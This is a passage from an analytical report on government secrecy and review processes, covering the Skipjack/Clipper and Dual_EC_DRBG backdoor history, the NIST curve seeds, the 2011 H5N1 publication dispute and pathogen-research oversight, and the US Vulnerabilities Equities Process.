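This arithmetic is correct, but the forecast is reassuring only if breaking DES was very expensive in 1993. The reviewers noted that nobody had demonstrated a break. That August, the cryptographer Michael Wiener presented a design for a $1 million machine that would find a DES key in about three and a half hours. The reviewers' most speculative example was a $1.2 billion machine that could try every Skipjack key in a year. A rich government might have afforded one well before the 36 years were up.

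The first serious problem with Clipper was in its escrow system. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, tested a prototype card that used the same system and found that a user could replace the LEAF with a fake one that the receiving device would accept. The call would still be encrypted, but the police could not recover its key. According to The New York Times (1994), Denning did not think this undermined Clipper, but said "it's good to know what the vulnerabilities are".

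NIST (1994) insisted that the system had met its basic design objective. Stewart Baker, a former NSA general counsel quoted in *A history of backdoors* (2015), stressed that Blaze had not questioned the security the chip gave its users. This is true, but the government had proposed Clipper instead of an ordinary cipher so that the police could listen in, and a determined user could switch off that access.

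NSA staff had briefed the reviewers on the structure of the LEAF, but the reviewers put off their verdict on it to a final report because parts of the escrow system were still being designed. They said so plainly in the interim report. Still, the public had an expert verdict only on the strongest component, and the LEAF was the one that failed. Jim Bidzos, whose company sold a rival encryption product, had told Gomes before the review was finished that it would be of limited value because it covered only a portion of Clipper. His complaint about scope was fair, although he was worried about hidden ways to capture messages and the flaw turned out to be a way to hide them.

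The government eventually gave up on key escrow. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* lists several proposed explanations, including legal challenges, growing public knowledge about cryptography, and the industry's fear of losing foreign customers.

In June 1998 the NSA declassified Skipjack, so anyone could test the 1993 verdict. The cipher scrambles each block of data in 32 rounds. Within months Biham, Shamir and Alex Biryukov had found a way to break a 31-round version slightly faster than by brute force. Nobody has published a practical attack on all 32 rounds. The five reviewers were right that Skipjack was sound, but its margin of safety was thinner than "no significant risk" suggests. The 1998 attack used a new variant of differential cryptanalysis, which the reviewers could hardly have tested for in 1993. Publication let many more cryptographers examine the cipher, with no time limit.

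### Dual_EC_DRBG

The third secret was a relationship between two points used in Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that came from the NSA. Encryption needs keys that nobody can guess, so it depends on these generators, which are programs that turn a secret starting number into a long stream of unpredictable numbers. NIST approved four of them in the mid-2000s, and Dual_EC_DRBG was much slower than the other three.

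The Dual_EC_DRBG generator relies on an elliptic curve, a set of points satisfying an equation, with a rule for adding two points to get a third. Multiplying a point by a whole number means adding it to itself that many times. A computer can do this quickly even when the number is enormous, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the number from the starting point and the result. The generator uses two fixed points, P and Q, which the standard printed without an explanation of how the NSA had chosen them.

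1. The generator holds a secret number, s.
2. It multiplies Q by s and outputs most of the result as random bits.
3. It multiplies P by s, and the result gives it a new secret number for the next round.

Suppose whoever chose the points knows a number d such that P = dQ. That person can recover sQ from the output by finding the few missing bits through trial and error. Multiplying sQ by d gives dsQ, which equals sP, the generator's next secret number. From then on, the person can predict everything the generator produces, including other people's encryption keys. Nobody else can do this, because nobody knows how to find d from P and Q alone.

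Cloudflare's *How the NSA (may have) put a backdoor in RSA's cryptography* (2014) defines a backdoor as an intentional flaw that lets someone bypass a system's security. In August 2007, two Microsoft cryptographers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed at a conference that the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG could contain one. They did not accuse the NSA of putting it there. They had no way of knowing, because they could show mathematically that d, the number needed to use the backdoor, existed, but not whether anyone had kept it.

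The NSA could have answered them easily. If it had derived the points from a public phrase by a standard procedure, it could have published the phrase to show that it could not have chosen d first. It offered no such explanation, and NIST kept the generator in the standard for years. Users could in principle generate their own points, but according to Surf Wiki, an online encyclopedia, the wording of the standard meant that a product could get federal certification only if it used the original ones.

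In September 2013 newspapers reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards, and named this generator as an example. NIST promptly advised people to stop using it and dropped it the following year. Cloudflare also mentions an allegation that the NSA had paid the security company RSA to use the generator. RSA denied knowingly adopting a flawed one. The NSA has never admitted to a backdoor, but its research director, Michael Wertheimer, later called its failure to drop the generator after the 2007 warning "regrettable".

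NIST then asked for an outside review of itself. A panel of seven experts, including the cryptographer Ronald Rivest and the internet pioneer Vint Cerf, reported in July 2014. They found that NIST relied too heavily on the NSA's expertise and said it should hire more cryptographers of its own, so that it could judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. Each member also published an individual assessment, and Rivest wrote in his that it was highly likely the NSA had designed the generator to leak users' keys to itself.

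The panel reviewed NIST well and could establish how a civilian agency had come to publish numbers it could not explain. But only the NSA could say where the numbers had come from, and the panel had no power to make it answer. Two people with no special access had described the problem in public seven years before the review, but NIST acted only after a leak.

### The elliptic-curve seeds

After the Dual_EC_DRBG affair, people re-examined some older numbers from the same source. In 2000 NIST had published standard elliptic curves for digital signatures, which prove that a message comes from a particular sender. One of them, P-256, now protects much of the web. The designers had produced each curve by putting a number called a seed through a hash function and using the result to set part of the curve's equation. As Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts, the NSA had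 supplied the seeds without explanation.

Hashing a seed prevents anyone from choosing a weak curve first and then finding a seed that leads to it. But someone who knows of a secret weakness that affects one curve in a million can try about a million seeds and publish one that produces a weak curve. *How to manipulate curve standards* (2015) analyses this kind of sabotage as a game in which a central authority called Jerry generates a curve, along with supporting data that will persuade the public to accept it. The paper estimates what such sabotage would require. It gives the NIST seeds as an example of supporting data but does not accuse any particular standard of being sabotaged.

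The name was presumably a joke about Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician who had provided the seeds. Solinas, who died in 2023, recalled making them from a phrase like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Neither he nor Bob Reiter, the colleague who wrote the code, could remember the exact words.

The security engineer Steve Weis asked NIST for documents on the seeds, and in September 2019 it replied that it had none. The correspondence appears in his *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters*, where he asks incredulously whether NIST really has no documentation of its own recommendations. Inc. Russia reports that the NSA stopped answering him. In 2023 the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda offered $12,288 for the original phrases, or triple that if the winner gave the money to charity. People tried to guess the phrases for the next three years, but the phrases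 had never existed.

On 16 October 2026 Anthropic announced that an internal version of its AI model Claude had worked out in less than half an hour how the NSA made the seeds. Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026) describes the method. An employee asked the model the question without giving it any clues. The model set aside the story about the phrase and tested 34 combinations of random number generators that were common in the 1990s. In several seeds, the top bit of each 32-bit block was zero. This pattern is typical of a generator called lrand48 and had a 1 in 5,810 chance of occurring by accident. The model then reconstructed the generator's internal state from fragments preserved in other seeds and ran the generator backwards to its starting point.

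The starting points were times on a computer's clock. All ten fell between May 1997 and April 1998, when the NSA was preparing the curves. The seed for P-256 was the 1,842nd candidate the program tried in a run that began on 16 August 1997.

In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) confirmed the result by writing a separate program that reproduces the seeds. Anyone can do the same, so nobody has to trust Anthropic, Valsorda or the NSA. None of the official reviews of DES, Skipjack or NIST gave the public anything so easy to check.

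The finding also limits how much the NSA could have cheated. Valsorda supposes that the agency could have picked any second in 1997 and 1998, and any of the first 16 usable candidates after it. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, so the agency would have had about a billion choices, or about 2³⁰. In 2017 the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described a way to hide a weakness, but it needed about 2⁷⁰ choices, a trillion times as many. Valsorda concludes that the finding rules out this method, and that a billion choices are too few for any backdoor that only the NSA could use.

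Some details remain unexplained. The program should have produced about twice as many usable seeds as the NSA published. On the run that led to P-256, for instance, the 876th candidate was also usable, but the agency skipped it. Valsorda considered several explanations, including a bug, but found none that fitted well. Infobae reports that Anthropic also could not account for one seed from another family of curves, or for the starting points that the standard specifies on most of the main curves. These gaps are much less worrying now that the rest of the procedure has turned out to be ordinary.

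This may not have been a secret decision. The NSA could have withheld the explanation in 1997 because it withholds most things, and then lost it. If so, a sentence in the standard giving the name of the generator and the times would have prevented decades of speculation without helping an attacker. If the agency had wanted to wait, it could still have published a hash of its notes.

It is hard to say how much damage the silence did. Anthropic says that most researchers already trusted the curves, and Valsorda agrees that practitioners had no serious concerns. Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes argued convincingly in 2015 that the NSA was unlikely to have known of a weakness that everyone else had missed for so long. But in 2013 the cryptographer Bruce Schneier advised readers of the *Guardian* to prefer older methods to elliptic curves, because the NSA influenced the curves' constants when it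 could. The older methods are slower and need much longer keys.

The suspicion was reasonable given what people knew. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, points out that the NSA had put a backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG, another standard with unexplained numbers. After that, the agency could not expect people to trust its other unexplained choices, even when it had done nothing wrong. Valsorda thinks the speculation harmed confidence in sound systems, which was partly why the bounty was offered. He now recommends the NIST curves over Curve25519, the rival design by Bernstein that many developers had adopted, though both will soon give way to quantum-resistant methods.

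## The bird flu papers of 2011 and the review of risky pathogen research

In 2011 two laboratories made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, and each sent a journal a paper explaining how. The American government asked the journals to leave out the methods, then dropped the request within four months. Scientists and officials argued about this largely in public. When the government later approved similar experiments, it would not name the reviewers.

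### Why the papers worried a security board

H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but nearly all of them had caught it from birds rather than from other people. Ferrets catch and pass on influenza much as humans do, so a strain that spreads between ferrets might also spread between people. Ron Fouchier, of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, submitted one of the papers to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the Universities of Wisconsin and Tokyo, submitted the other to *Nature*. Fouchier had already announced his result at a conference. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes him as calling the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

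Health officials who knew which genetic changes mattered could watch for them in wild and farmed birds. But a hostile group could use the same information to make the virus, and a careless laboratory could release it. The journals' editors asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) for advice. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* describes the board as having 25 voting members from fields such as microbiology, public health, law enforcement and scientific publishing, and non-voting representatives of 15 federal bodies.

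The board voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full. It advised the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out any details that would let someone repeat the experiments. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board's main reason was that the likely benefits to science and public health did not justify the security risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded the research, announced the advice on 20 December 2011. CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* reported that the advice was not binding and that board members called it a first.

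This was a very shallow secret, because the public knew that the viruses existed, who had made them, what was missing from the papers and why. The board treated the methods as the information hazard and did not try to keep the idea secret, which was sensible because Fouchier had already made it public.

### A pause announced in public

On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in such work. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, they agreed to do no research that made highly pathogenic H5N1 viruses more transmissible in mammals, and no experiments with live viruses already shown to spread between ferrets. They defended their research as safe and important, but acknowledged the "intense public debate" and wanted time to look for a solution.

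In the announcement, the researchers stated publicly what they would stop doing and for how long, and they signed their names. A signatory who broke the promise could not easily have published the results. But nobody inspected the laboratories, and the pause did not bind anyone who had not signed. A company's public promise to pause AI training can have the same weakness.

The pause, planned for 60 days, lasted a year. Late in 2012 three of the leading researchers called for the work to resume, arguing that the conditions for it "have been met in some countries and are close to being met in others". In January 2013 the 39 original signatories and one more declared the pause over, except in countries that had not yet settled their rules, including the United States. American-funded work therefore had to wait until the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department,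 issued funding criteria the following month.

The people who wanted to do the experiments therefore decided both when to stop and when to restart. This arrangement is poor in principle, but they paused for about ten months longer than they had promised, and governments wrote new rules during that extra time.

### Why the details could not go to approved readers only

The board always meant for some people to have access to the methods. In the December statement, which the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy (2012) reproduced, NIH promised a way to give secure access to people with a legitimate need. *Science* replied that its decision would depend heavily on seeing a written plan for this access.

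Somebody had to choose who could read the details, and the list would have been long. Vets and health officials in the Asian and African countries where H5N1 was circulating were among the people with the best claim to see them. Details shared with hundreds of laboratories in dozens of countries would probably not have stayed secret.

The choice was also diplomatically awkward. On 30 December the World Health Organization (WHO) warned that the research could undermine its new Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, under which countries share flu viruses and expect benefits such as vaccines in return. Fouchier had started from a virus from Indonesia, which had stopped sharing samples a few years earlier because it feared that other countries would turn them into vaccines it could not afford. Indonesia might well have objected if American officials had decided which of its scientists could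 read the results. The board's chair insisted that the United States did not mean to dominate a global issue, but the American government had offered to run the scheme.

The law also made it harder to share the methods with selected scientists while withholding them from the public. American export controls generally exempt research that scientists mean to publish. If the authors withheld their methods, they might lose the exemption and need a licence to send them to a colleague abroad. If a federal agency held the full papers to distribute them, anyone could request them under the Freedom of Information Act, and officials were not sure they could refuse. The Dutch government separately insisted that Fouchier obtain an export licence before he sent his revised paper to *Science*.

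On 16 and 17 February 2012 the WHO brought 22 people together in Geneva, including Fouchier, Kawaoka, research funders and representatives of the journals. They concluded that nobody could set up restricted access quickly enough, and that publishing the papers in full after a delay would serve public health better than publishing them with the methods removed. They also asked the researchers to extend the pause.

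### The vote in March

The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions of both papers. It unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further scientific review and revision (NSABB, 2012).

The board explained that the revised papers did not seem to contain information that would immediately enable misuse. It had also seen new evidence that knowing the mutations could improve bird flu monitoring, and it argued that countries can prepare for a pandemic together only if they share information freely. Outsiders could judge these reasons once the papers came out, but not the classified intelligence briefing that members also heard.

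Some of the facts had also changed, or at least become clearer. Fouchier had explained that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air did not die of it, which many people had not understood from the early reports. Kawaoka's virus, a hybrid of H5N1 and a human flu strain, did not kill ferrets either, which probably made that vote easier.

Akst's *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Gov’t* reported that the NIH director, Francis Collins, and the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, accepted the new advice in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

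It is still hard to say whether publication was right. Nobody is known to have used the papers to do harm, but that would probably be true even if publication had created a small risk of a catastrophe. The benefits are also disputed. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the wider field of "gain-of-function research of concern", meaning experiments that could make a microbe more dangerous to people. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) found that such work had taught scientists how pathogens infect people and spread, but found no broad agreement on how far it had led directly to vaccines or treatments. Seven of the eight experts the auditors interviewed could not name an outbreak that had definitely resulted from such research. The eighth thought that it had caused the COVID-19 pandemic "beyond a reasonable doubt".

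### Who had a stake in the answer

NIH had the clearest conflict of interest. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* reports that a single award from an NIH institute funded both studies. NIH also provided the board's staff, and its director, Francis Collins, was one of the officials the board advised. On 30 December 2011, ten days after NIH announced that the board wanted the methods withheld, Collins and two colleagues defended the research in the *Washington Post* as a risk worth taking.

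The board itself looks more independent. In December it unanimously opposed full publication of work that its own sponsor, NIH, had paid for, which a board that existed to please NIH would hardly have done. Its reversal is more open to suspicion. In a letter that soon leaked, Michael Osterholm, a board member who directs CIDRAP and had opposed publishing Fouchier's paper, complained that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers for the March meeting to produce the result they got. Osterholm had lost the vote, and the new evidence gave the majority a respectable reason to change its mind. Still, officials who choose the speakers can influence the board's decision without having any formal power over it.

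The Geneva group had a much larger stake than the board, since it included both authors and some of their funders, but it also knew far more about influenza. It is therefore hard to tell why the two groups disagreed in February. Flu researchers may have favoured publication because they wanted to protect their field, or because they understood better than a law enforcement expert how much the details would help to monitor the virus. The WHO could easily have reduced this problem by hearing the authors as witnesses and asking them to leave before the group reached its conclusions.

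### From the funding pause to the 2017 framework

In the summer of 2014 the public learned of several accidents at federal laboratories, including some with anthrax and H5N1. On 17 October the White House announced that the government would stop funding new experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It asked researchers who already had funding for such work to stop voluntarily. The government publicly explained its pause, as the flu researchers had explained theirs in 2012. This time the funder stopped the work, and the pause lasted more than three years.

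HHS ended the funding pause in December 2017, when it adopted a framework for reviewing proposals to make potential pandemic pathogens more dangerous. A department-level group would judge each proposal by eight criteria, including whether the benefits to society justified the risks, and then advise the agency that wanted to fund it.

The group could review only the proposals referred to it. At the NIH institute that funds most of this research, an internal committee decided which proposals to refer, so the funder chose which of its own projects the group could review. In the approximately seven years to July 2025, NIH referred four projects. Its most disputed decision was not to refer research on bat coronaviruses that it funded at the Wuhan Institute of Virology through an American organisation, EcoHealth Alliance. NIH reasoned that nobody had shown that these viruses could infect humans.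 That may have been a fair reading of the framework, but no outside reviewer could challenge it before the work went ahead.

### Approvals without names or reasons

In February 2019 *Science* revealed that the group had approved two flu projects, one led by Kawaoka and the other involving Fouchier. HHS had not announced the approvals and would not publish the reviews or the reviewers' names. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Tom Inglesby protested in the *Washington Post* that the government was funding dangerous experiments it did not want people to know about.

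HHS answered that the reviews contained proprietary information and details of a competition for grants. These are reasonable grounds for withholding some of the material. Scientists do not want rivals to read the unpublished ideas in their grant applications, and reviewers may criticise a powerful colleague more frankly if the colleague will never find out. Reviewers of pathogen research also have reason to fear harassment, especially since the pandemic.

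But these reasons justify much less secrecy than HHS imposed. HHS could have explained in a page why it thought the benefits outweighed the risks, without revealing anything that would help a rival or a terrorist. Ordinary grant reviewers at NIH work under similar confidentiality, yet NIH publishes who sits on their panels without revealing who reviewed which application. In June 2025 it also began posting the names of everyone on its registered institutional biosafety committees, the local bodies that review much of this research, and told institutions to publish the committees' meeting minutes.

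GAO's auditors had proposed a milder remedy in January 2023, recommending that HHS publish the composition and expertise of the review group and explain how it applied its criteria. HHS could have done this without naming anyone. It neither agreed nor disagreed, and by December 2025 it had still not carried out the recommendation. In their 2026 report, the auditors found that HHS agencies already gave other federal officials more information about risks and safeguards than they gave the public. Some HHS officials told the auditors they would support publishing general information of this kind, which makes it harder to believe that security required withholding it.

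HHS now publishes short accounts of the four projects that NIH referred. Researchers changed three of them, or removed parts, to make them acceptable for funding, and HHS did not fund the fourth. These accounts suggest that the group did not approve projects automatically, though four cases are very few to judge by.

The NSABB returned to the subject in 2023 and found wide gaps in the oversight, according to *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*, by U.S. Right to Know, a group that campaigns against such research. The board recommended that the rules cover any engineered virus that could overwhelm a health system, even if it killed only a small share of the people it infected. The White House responded in May 2024 with a broader policy, due to take effect a year later, but did not create the independent agency that some critics wanted. Zimmer and Mueller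 (2024) reported in the *New York Times* that Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus but was disappointed that the government would tell the public little about the risky research it reviewed.

### The 2026 policy and the missing board

The 2024 policy hardly had time to work before President Trump ordered the White House science office, on 5 May 2025, to revise or replace it and to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. NIH began suspending projects in June. The order's deadlines passed without a new policy, which a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH told Reason (2025) was "very disappointing".

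The new policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, finally appeared in July 2026. It bans federal funding for experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as increasing its transmissibility or changing which species it can infect, if the result could seriously harm society. The possible harms include information hazards. Wain-Hobson concludes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that the ban covers experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

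Research that only might have such a result can still receive funding, but a single "independent third-party review body" must first examine it. The policy would change several arrangements that critics had objected to.

| | 2017 framework in practice | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| How a project reaches the reviewers | The funding agency refers it | Researchers declare in writing whether the rules apply, and agencies check. The board may audit up to 25 percent of the "no" answers each year |
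| Reviewers | Unnamed | Officials and experts, whom the board must name and confirm to be free of conflicts of interest |
| What the public learns | Short accounts of four projects | A yearly report on the board's recommendations |
| Who makes the final decision | The funding agency | The funding agency |

The audits are the best of these changes, because they let reviewers look for projects that should have come to them but did not. The rule on conflicts of interest is weaker than it sounds. The policy does not define a conflict or make clear whether the public will see the names. The funding agencies also set up the board, and government officials will sit on it, so an official may have no tie to a particular project and still work for the agency that wants to fund it.

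Each research institution must also set up a committee of at least five experts to assess the risks of its own proposals. The policy encourages but does not require institutions to include local residents, who would be among the first people exposed if a virus escaped.

The yearly report may leave out anything that could compromise national security, the safety of the research, confidential business information, personal details or intellectual property. More seriously, the board has to report only its recommendations, not the reasons for them. It will mainly decide which experiments are dangerous enough to fall under the ban, and the definition leaves a lot of room for judgment. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes Lipsitch's view that the results could range "from too permissive to too restrictive". The American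 Society for Microbiology fears they will be too restrictive. In a public statement quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, it warned that shutting down such broad categories of research would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. If the board does not publish its reasoning, scientists will have to guess which experiments are banned, and outsiders will be unable to tell whether the board treats similar projects alike.

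The government gave itself until 18 October 2026 to create the board and until 17 November to publish guidance for research institutions. It does not appear to have announced either by early December. Harvard Medical School, whose online list of rule changes has entries as late as 16 November, still advised its researchers to watch for NIH's guidance. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps projects that NIH has flagged as potentially dangerous paused until NIH's own requirements are in place. Some of these projects, which are still waiting for the government to name reviewers, have now been on hold for longer than the flu researchers' pause of 2012.

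## Keeping or disclosing software flaws: the US Vulnerabilities Equities Process

When a government discovers a flaw in widely used software, it can tell the maker, who can repair it for everyone, or it can keep the flaw secret and use it to break into other people's computers. It cannot do both for long, because the repair also stops the government from using the flaw. A flaw that the maker does not know about is called a zero-day, because the maker has had no days to fix it.

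A government cannot say which flaws it is keeping. If it announced that it had a way into a particular router, the maker and criminals would look for the flaw, and the people it was spying on would switch to another router. But it can say how it decides which flaws to keep, as the United States has done since November 2017, when it published the charter of its Vulnerabilities Equities Process. ("Equities" is Washington jargon for the interests that agencies have in a decision.) This is second-order publicity, because the rules are public while nearly every decision stays secret.

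Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator who released the charter, argued that the government needs some flaws to use against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked" (quoted in National Cryptologic Foundation, *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight*, 2017). This is a good reason to keep some flaws, since a court order can't compel a foreign intelligence service to cooperate. But every flaw the government keeps also leaves hospitals and banks at home that use the software open to attack.

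### How the process came to light

The US government created the process in 2010 and classified its existence. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* describes how the public learned of it. In April 2014 security researchers announced Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that many websites use to encrypt traffic. Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known about Heartbleed for at least two years and had used it for spying. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies, denied this and, to support its denial, revealed that the government had a formal process for deciding whether to disclose flaws, "biased toward responsibly disclosing such vulnerabilities".

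Outsiders now knew what to ask for. The Electronic Frontier Foundation sued under the Freedom of Information Act, and by 2016 the government had released the 2010 charter with redactions. This fits Pozen's point that freedom of information requests are of little use until someone knows the secret exists.

The 2014 statement was also misleading, because the public learned from it that a rule existed but not that the agencies had failed to follow it for about three years. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, told Zero Day that between 2010 and 2013 only the NSA reviewed flaws, and that it did so internally instead of bringing in the other agencies as the charter required.

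### EternalBlue

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools stolen from the NSA. One of them, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in how Windows computers share files and let an attacker run programs on another machine without a password. Former officials told the *Washington Post* that the NSA had used it for more than five years.

The NSA reportedly warned Microsoft once it feared that it had lost control of EternalBlue, and Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published the tool on 14 April. On 12 May, attackers whom the US government later identified as North Korean used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom. WannaCry reached about 150 countries and forced English hospitals to cancel appointments. On 27 June, NotPetya, a more destructive program that the United States blamed on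 the Russian military, spread partly through the same flaw.

The NSA was not solely to blame, because the fix had been available for 59 days when WannaCry struck and many of the victims had not installed it. But if the NSA had reported the flaw five years earlier, far more of the victims' computers would have had the fix, or newer software, by 2017. The case also shows that knowledge of a secret flaw can get out even if nobody else discovers it, because someone can steal it from the agency that keeps it.

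Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) reported that demands for openness grew after the leak. The White House published its revised charter on 15 November, about six months after WannaCry.

### What the 2017 charter requires

The process covers newly discovered flaws that are not publicly known, whether the government found them itself or got them from a contractor or a foreign partner. There are exemptions.

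1. The agency that has the flaw describes it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends disclosing or keeping it.
2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day. They have five business days to say whether the flaw affects their work and whether they agree.
3. If they disagree, their experts try to settle the matter. If that fails, it goes to the Equities Review Board.
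4. The board looks for a consensus and otherwise votes. An agency that loses the vote can appeal to the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy.
5. If the decision is to disclose, the agency tells the maker, within seven business days where possible. If the decision is to keep the flaw, the board reconsiders it every year until the government discloses it or it becomes known some other way. The board must reconsider much faster if the government learns that criminals or a foreign state are using it.

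Ten departments and agencies sit on the board: Defense (including the NSA and Cyber Command), the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, Justice, Homeland Security, State, Treasury, Commerce, Energy, and the White House budget office.

The agencies weigh four kinds of consideration. The defensive ones include how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a fix. The agencies also ask how useful the flaw is for intelligence, police work or military operations, and whether another method would do. The third and fourth considerations are how exposure would affect the government's relations with industry and with other countries. The charter favours disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw.

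These are sensible questions, but the charter gives no formula for combining the answers. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, told Zero Day that even Microsoft finds the risk hard to judge, because other companies build its code into medical devices and banking machines without its knowledge. The board presumably knows less than Microsoft about where that code is used.

The board also has intermediate options. It can warn only selected organisations, or let an agency use the flaw within limits.

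The exemptions are the weakest part of the charter. If an agency bought a flaw under a non-disclosure agreement, or received it from a foreign government under a similar promise, it only has to report the flaw to the board's chair, not submit it for review. According to Zero Day, a seller would want a non-disclosure agreement if it planned to sell the same flaw to other customers. The exemption therefore covers the flaws that somebody else is most likely to have.

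### One number, and the numbers missing

Since 2019 the law has required the director of national intelligence to send the congressional intelligence committees a classified report on the process each year, with an unclassified appendix for the public. The statute, reproduced by CustomsMobile, specifies what the report and appendix must contain.

| Yearly figure | Intelligence committees | Public |
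|---|---|---|
| Flaws submitted for review | Yes | No |
| Flaws disclosed | Yes | Yes |
| Flaws exempt from review, by category | Yes | No |
| Disclosed flaws known to be fixed | Required, but nobody collects it | Required, but nobody collects it |
| Flaws kept | Only roughly, by subtraction | No |

Only the appendix for the 2023 fiscal year seems to have become public. Senator Ron Wyden published the document, which is three short paragraphs long, in early 2025. The government disclosed 39 flaws, 29 of them new and 10 that had come up in earlier years, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. The government could not say how many of the 39 the makers had fixed. This is a strange gap after EternalBlue, since disclosure protects nobody until the maker writes a fix and users install it.

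Officials have often said that they disclose more than 90 percent of the flaws they review. This cannot be confirmed from the appendix, which lists 29 disclosures of new flaws in 2023 but not the number submitted. Officials would have kept about three of 32 new flaws if they disclosed 90 percent, and 29 of 58 if they disclosed half.

The ten older flaws are more informative, because the government must have been holding at least that many when the year began. If it kept only three new flaws a year, it would have needed more than three years to accumulate ten. The 90 percent claim could still be true, because earlier years may have brought more submissions. The appendix does not explain why the board changed its mind about the ten or how long the government had held them.

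### Reviewers with a stake in the answer

Every member of the board has a stake in its decisions. The NSA finds flaws, runs the secretariat and has a say in whether to disclose them. It helps that the agencies' interests conflict. The Treasury wants banks to be secure and Commerce wants foreigners to trust American software, so both have reason to question the CIA when it says it needs a particular flaw. But the agencies deal with one another repeatedly and can trade favours, and no member represents only the people whose computers are at risk.

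An aide to Senator Ron Wyden told Zero Day that the public does not know how many decisions are unanimous, how often the agencies that hack outvote those that defend against hacking, or how many cases end in an appeal. The government could publish all three figures without helping anyone find a flaw. Counts might tell a foreign government a little about the size of the American stockpile, but percentages would not.

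In 2016 Ari Schwartz and Rob Knake, two former White House cybersecurity officials, proposed moving the secretariat from the NSA to Homeland Security and having independent watchdogs within government monitor the process. In 2017 members of Congress introduced the PATCH Act, which would have written the board into law with Homeland Security as its chair. Congress did not pass it. Others have wanted someone from outside government to take part in the decisions.

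The government has mostly defended keeping flaws secret and has said little in public about why outsiders should not review its choices. Joyce called weighing the risks "a vital responsibility of the Federal Government", which explains why officials should make the decision but not why nobody else should check it. A better objection to outside review is that a leak about a single flaw could end an intelligence operation, and each new reviewer adds to that risk. Another is that many of the outsiders who understand software flaws work for companies that make the software or sell the flaws.

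These objections are much stronger against outside members than against auditors. Once the makers had fixed the flaws, a small team with security clearances could examine a sample of old cases and report whether the board had followed its own criteria. The government could still object to publishing details, because a foreign ministry that learned when the NSA had used a flaw could search its old records for signs of a break-in. But the auditors could leave those details out and still report how often the board had underestimated the danger.

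The process also depends on the president's goodwill. Only the reporting duties are set by law, so an administration can rewrite the charter as long as it tells the intelligence committees. Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, warned in early 2025 that the Trump administration might reverse the default and keep flaws secret unless there was a reason to disclose them. The administration does not appear to have published a new charter since then, but the agencies could become much more inclined to keep flaws secret under the existing one.

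### When AI finds flaws in bulk

The agencies designed the process for a modest number of cases. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected companies and researchers a specialised AI model. The project found more than 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026, according to the Times Leader editorial *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature*. If the NSA found 1 percent as many, the agencies would have about 1,300 cases to review, 33 times the number of flaws they disclosed in 2023.

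Most of those flaws would be useless to a spy. Jay Gazlay, an official at the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, said in October that "most vulnerabilities can be safely ignored", according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*. But the flaws that AI finds seem more likely to be useful. Google researchers found that half of the flaws probably discovered by AI let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26 percent of the others, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). The NSA is reportedly already using Mythos, a model that Anthropic withheld from the public because of its hacking ability, for offensive operations (Semafor, *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking*).

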